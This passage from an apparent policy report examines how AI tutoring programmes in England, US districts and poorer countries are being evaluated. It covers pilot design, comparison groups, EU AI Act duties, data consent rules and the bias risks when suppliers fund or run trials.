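When ministers announced the plan, they cited research on human tutors showing that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months. Becky Francis, who runs the Education Endowment Foundation, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The foundation found that human tuition worked best in sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week. Maths-Whizz pupils averaged little more than one such session a week, so even an AI tutor that taught as well as a person would have to be used far more than most school software.

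The Tutors' Association, which represents private tutors in Britain, raised a different problem in Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Its president, John Nichols, said one teacher could not look closely at every conversation in a class and asked what would happen if a child told the AI about abuse. The association wanted a smaller test before a national launch.

Susan Acland-Hood, the Department for Education's most senior official, had recently told MPs that the tutors would support teaching, mainly through help outside the classroom, such as with homework. She promised careful evaluation: "If it does not work, we will not do it."

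Her answer partly meets the association's request, since the programme does begin with pilots. But the government hasn't said what result would count as not working, so a gain of 0.02 SD, or a gain for everyone except disadvantaged pupils, could be called a success or a failure. The pilots also take place under teacher supervision, although the tutors are meant to be used for homework too. Pupils at home have no teacher watching and more reason to ask for the answer, so a good result in the pilots may not carry over. The government should test the tutors at home too, and then measure learning with a supervised test in school.

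Teachers are also doubtful. In a National Education Union survey, 14% of members in English state schools supported AI tutoring and 49% opposed it, according to Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*. Some opponents thought disadvantaged pupils needed contact with a person, and others suspected it was a way to avoid giving schools more money. Teachers who distrust a tool are less likely to make time for it, though the survey can't show whether the tutors work.

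The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS evidence on the use of artificial intelligence and EdTech in education* (2026) urged the department to evaluate how the effects of classroom technology differ between groups. This is worth doing because the Education Endowment Foundation describes the effect of educational technology on disadvantaged pupils as "even smaller and less certain" than its mixed effect overall, although Maths-Whizz was an exception.

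Cost could also widen the gap. Kester Brewin, a former teacher who researches the future of work, told the House of Commons Education Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the price of using AI could spike like the price of oil, leaving poorer schools unable to pay for more once they had used up their allowance. A district can check for this by recording which schools have pupils who hit usage limits.

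*Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)*, submitted to the same committee, argues that AI tutors are spreading on the basis of commercial claims, without the piloting that changes to teaching usually get. Tollon and Wieczorek worry most about children's sense of self and their ability to form relationships, which no test in England's plans would measure. Their criticism about the lack of piloting applies more to products that schools buy for themselves than to the government's programme.

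### American districts

In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade had already given Gemini to its high-school pupils. Neither a ban for everyone nor a rollout to all high-school pupils leaves a comparison group. If scores in Los Angeles rise or fall this year, the district won't be able to tell whether the ban contributed.

Los Angeles could still use the year to give pupils an unaided test before any tools return. If it lets the tools back, it could randomly choose which schools get them first. Miami-Dade has few high-school pupils without Gemini to use as a comparison group, but it could randomly choose schools where teachers receive training in Gemini's Guided Learning mode. That would show whether the training helps, but not whether pupils would have been better off without Gemini.

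The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* warns that American states and districts are buying AI tutors before there is enough evidence to guide them. The SCALE Initiative says some states are spending millions on products such as Amira, an AI reading tutor, that most children don't use for long enough to benefit.

The largest attempt to measure such products is by Accelerate, which commissioned evaluations of AI tools in 2025–26 and gave each supplier an independent research partner. The evaluations followed about 21,000 pupils in 14 states and compared those who used a tool with similar pupils who didn't. They were designed to meet Tier 2 of the evidence standards in American education law, which accepts carefully matched groups without random assignment. Accelerate chose suppliers whose products schools were already using, so there was no stage gate.

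Matching pupils on earlier scores and family income can still pair a pupil with one who is keener on maths, and a larger sample can't fix this. In the ten-school example at the start, matching on earlier scores would remove some of the gap that the tutor didn't cause, but nobody could say how much.

In September 2026 Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every study over the following months, including the disappointing ones. This helps a lot, because unpublished failures make a whole class of products look better than it is. One result, apparently from this set of studies, is already public. Liu compared heavier and lighter users of Goblins in Deer Valley, but that comparison doesn't show what a district should expect from offering the tool to everyone.

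The evidence is at least growing. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found 20 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, none of them in American schools. By November 2026 the Stanford count had risen to 52.

### National programmes in poorer countries

According to Brookings, governments have often judged national technology programmes by the number of devices delivered or pupils reached. It cites a 2023 review of more than 13,000 studies, in which an expert panel rated eight ways of improving learning in poorer countries as good value. None of the eight was a technology programme, and the panel rated handing out devices without changing teaching as a bad buy.

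Only about 40% of the world's primary schools had internet access in 2022. Brookings argues that AI will struggle to reach the schools that lost most during the pandemic closures. A national average taken from connected schools would leave out pupils at these hard-to-reach schools.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding who gets a place at a school, marking pupils' work, and assessing learning to steer what a pupil does next. An AI tutor that only explains a topic may fall outside these rules, but one that grades answers and uses the grades to choose the next lesson probably falls inside them. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Schools must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These logs would help staff investigate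 a harmful reply.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027. They don't bind English schools, though a British supplier that sells to schools in the EU will have to comply. They also don't require suppliers to show that pupils learn more, so a tutor could meet all of them and still lower exam scores.

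Data rules already apply to these rollouts. American law requires parents' consent before an online service collects personal information from children under 13, although schools can often consent on parents' behalf when the data serves only the school's purposes. Most of Miami-Dade's high-school pupils are too old for that rule, but a separate law on school records limits what a district can share with a supplier. British schools will usually need to assess the privacy risks before children start using an AI tutor. The English programme also bars companies from training AI on pupils' work without parents' permission.

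Consent can also distort a trial. If a district asks for permission only in the schools that won the lottery, pupils whose parents refuse will be missing from that group but not from the other. The district should ask every family before the lottery.

### When suppliers fund or run the trials

When England's pilots end, the eight companies will report on their own tutors' effects on pupils and teachers. Each will presumably hope to sell its product in the later tender, so a company that reports no gain may harm its own chances.

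A supplier can get a flattering result without falsifying anything, by choosing keen schools, a narrow test or a weak comparison, or by publishing only the studies that went well. A government-funded pilot of an evidence board for educational technology found that many firms made claims about their products' impact, most of which were "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of impact of ed tech often ‘fragmented and insufficient’, pilot finds*).

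Companies can also oversimplify the results of sound trials to promote their products. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* reports that LearnLM had a 5.5-point advantage over human tutors, but the trial could not rule out that there was no advantage. Google also puts factual errors at 0.1% of all messages, although the count covered only messages that tutors had changed. Eedi, Google's partner in the trial, has since described the results more carefully as "signposts, not conclusions".

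Refusing all trials that suppliers pay for would discard much of the best evidence. Eedi and Medly, both Pioneers, have put their products through randomised trials, which few of their competitors have done. Tests written by outsiders, as in Eedi's second trial with Google DeepMind and Google's own trial in Sierra Leone, remove one source of bias in a product's favour.

Even the evaluators may not be fully independent of the companies whose products they test. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is funding an Education Endowment Foundation project to help teachers find evidence on educational technology, and the foundation has commissioned a trial that includes Google's Gemini. The grant is for a separate project, so it isn't evidence of bias, but the trial's report should disclose it.

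A good arrangement separates paying for a trial from controlling it. Suppliers could pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the researchers, hold the data and publish the results whatever they show. The researchers would register the main test and the groups they planned to compare before any pupil logged in. England's Testbed could work this way, since its large trials already rely on public money and an outside foundation rather than on the companies. Its pilots are weaker because they rely on the companies' reports, but the government could ask an independent team to test the pupils instead.
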